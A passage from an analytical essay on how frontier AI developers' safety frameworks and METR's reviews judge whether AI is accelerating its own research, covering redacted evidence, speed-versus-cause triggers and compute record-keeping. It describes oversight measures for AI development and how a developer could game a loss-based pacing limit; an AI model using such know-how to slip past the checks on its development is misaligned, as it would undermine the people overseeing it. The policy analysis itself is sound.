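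The clause about cause also requires a forecast of even greater acceleration, so Anthropic could accept that AI had doubled the pace and still argue that the effect will fade. That argument would depend on something like *r*, which nobody knows well.

Anthropic's RSP has become more explicit about causes. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the 2024 version, which referred to AI that could "cause dramatic acceleration" but tested for this by measuring growth in the effective training compute of the world's most capable model. Under that test, a surge in spending on chips could have been mistaken for automated research.

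Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI check them for problems. It also plans ambitious security research, regular tests of its models' alignment, and outside review of its risk reports. It recommends stricter protections for the whole industry, including against theft by leading states, but doesn't commit to adopting them alone.

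### Other frameworks and the law

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds that require AI to have caused faster progress, though less explicitly. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the highest level for AI self-improvement covers a model that causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has one level for AI that can automate research teams and another for AI whose use has made progress substantially faster than the historical rate. Neither developer sets a standard of proof, like Anthropic's "plausible", for showing that AI was the cause. According to FutureSearch, which makes forecasts about AI, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google DeepMind's levels as not reached.

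OpenAI's highest threshold is a fivefold speed-up, much higher than Anthropic's threshold of a doubling. A developer that moved at three times its old pace because of AI would be well past Anthropic's threshold but short of OpenAI's. OpenAI also measures the speed-up against a fixed year, while Anthropic measures it against its own fastest period.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI passed in 2025, has no clause on attributing capability gains and no trigger based on the pace of progress. It covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. If Kaplan's figures are right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold, but one model above it is enough to bring the developer under the law. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, so their own frameworks largely determine how they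 treat automated research.

### METR's reviews of two risk reports

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Much of the case rested on a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. METR based its agreement mainly on later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

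The dispute over the August report was about whether the pace of progress had doubled. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also said it was less confident than before that it remained below that threshold, as SiliconANGLE reported. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

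The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty. In the policy's example, it is the difference between 76-fold and 81-fold growth in a year. METR's later estimate of 1.9 has a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so no available measurement could show whether Anthropic was above or below 2.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high.

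According to Cotra, Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's assessment and the policy show that Anthropic has already met it. I think Cotra is probably right, because the clause depends only on what Anthropic observes or expects and on whether AI is a plausible cause. With an estimate of 1.9 and a rising trend, it is hard to expect less than 2.

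### What Anthropic redacted and what outsiders can check

METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Brinsa quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledging that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR concluded that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

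Anthropic's reason is plausible. Evidence that a particular method made research faster is useful for attribution and, for the same reason, to competitors. Publishing it could also speed up the progress that safety rules are meant to manage. But the reason applies less well to totals. Anthropic could publish its monthly research compute as an index, with October 2025 set to 100, without revealing any method or even the number of chips.

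METR's agreement with Anthropic offers some protection because it let METR disclose that a redaction had affected its findings. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An October review on a different subject, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had opposite terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. An evaluator with little access may therefore be able to publish everything it learned, while one with more access may have to withhold the most useful parts.

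| Claim | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's released models have improved faster | The trend, using public benchmark scores |
| Unreleased models continue the trend | Little, unless Anthropic releases them or gives outsiders access |
| Faster growth in training compute was not the cause | Only rough estimates of compute |
| AI caused about 80% of the acceleration | Whether public evidence is consistent with it, not METR's main reasons |
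| No bottleneck will soon stop the acceleration | Very little, because Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis |

Publishing all the evidence might not settle the disagreement. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. A second evaluator with the same access would still help, because agreement between two independent judgments is stronger evidence than either alone. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full evidence. Either would improve on risk reports alone, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as valuable for transparency but still largely dependent on self-reporting.

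### Speed or cause as the trigger

A rule triggered by speed alone avoids arguments about cause, but the developer and the regulator still have to agree on what to measure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses 13 OpenAI models tested on held-out text from the company's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. That change would easily have triggered a rule that required action when the rate doubled. The figures don't identify the cause. Possible causes include larger models, more code in the training data and better algorithms, whether people or AI found them.

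Pretraining loss can also miss large gains because it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A speed rule therefore needs several measures, including some that cover the finished model.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they have reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Applying this rule would not require knowing how fast AI is progressing or what is causing the progress. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's objections, developers would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which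 has its own alignment problems, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could cheat the limit. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its measured loss would be infinite. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones. Unused algorithmic discoveries would also pile up while the limit held, and could cause a sudden jump in capabilities if someone stole them or the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because delay has value even if developers later make up some of the lost progress.

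The main weakness of a speed trigger is false alarms. OpenAI's scores began rising twice as fast in 2024, probably because of reasoning models, so a trigger meant to detect self-improvement would have gone off falsely. But a trigger meant to give governments and safety researchers time to adapt would have gone off correctly, because they had half as long to prepare, whatever the cause.

Measuring only the speed of progress can also miss automation. If growth in compute slowed while AI took over most of the research, the two effects could cancel out and leave the pace unchanged. Anthropic's separate test of whether AI could replace its researchers covers this case.

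A rule that requires attribution produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to apply. METR published its judgment on the July models 16 weeks after the date the judgment concerns. At double the old pace, 16 weeks would bring as much progress as about 32 weeks did before. The developer also holds most of the evidence and has a reason to prefer a long argument, especially if crossing the threshold would delay a product.

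I think faster progress alone should trigger the less burdensome safety measures, while the more burdensome ones should also depend on whether AI caused the speedup. Once the rate of progress had doubled on any of several agreed metrics, the developer would have to preserve its records, admit outside evaluators and strengthen its monitoring. It would then have a fixed period, perhaps eight weeks, to show that AI was not a substantial cause. If it failed, stricter measures such as limits on research compute would follow. A false alarm would then take up some staff time, and a developer with poor records would find it harder to avoid the stricter measures.

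In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) define work that improves AI capabilities for use in limits on compute. They similarly would rather include harmless work than leave out work that speeds up progress. That is sensible when companies can relabel their projects, but it is harder to justify for a rule that stops research altogether, because each false alarm would stop harmless work.

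### Records and reserved compute

An attribution rule would need records made before anyone knew whether the threshold would be crossed. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a database of everything a company does with its chips. Each entry would give the type of work, the user, the chips, the GPU-hours, the model and the data. They concede that a company under pressure could evade the basic version, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

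A 6% error in research compute would be small enough for attribution, because with an exponent of 0.45 for compute, it changes the predicted pace of progress by less than 3%. The exponent is far more uncertain, so evaluators would gain more from experiments than from more precise compute accounts. The compute database would also need to be linked to the records of staff, model access and budgets described in the previous section.

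The developer would have to keep its older internal models and their harnesses working so that evaluators could run experiments in which they randomly assign teams an old or a new model, or restart a research run without a particular tool. The rule should also let the evaluators choose which runs to repeat, because a developer could pick the ones that support its case.

AI developers should set aside some computing power in advance, so that evaluators don't have to compete with product teams for it. At $3 per hour for an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, a training run of 10²² FLOPs costs about $21,000, and a mirrored screen of 48 such runs would cost about $1 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, by You's estimate, and a thousandth of that would pay for about ten screens each quarter. Each run would still use up to 10,000 times less compute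 than a training run of 10²⁶ FLOPs, so evaluators would need to repeat the most important ablations at several scales and reserve part of the budget for one or two much larger runs.
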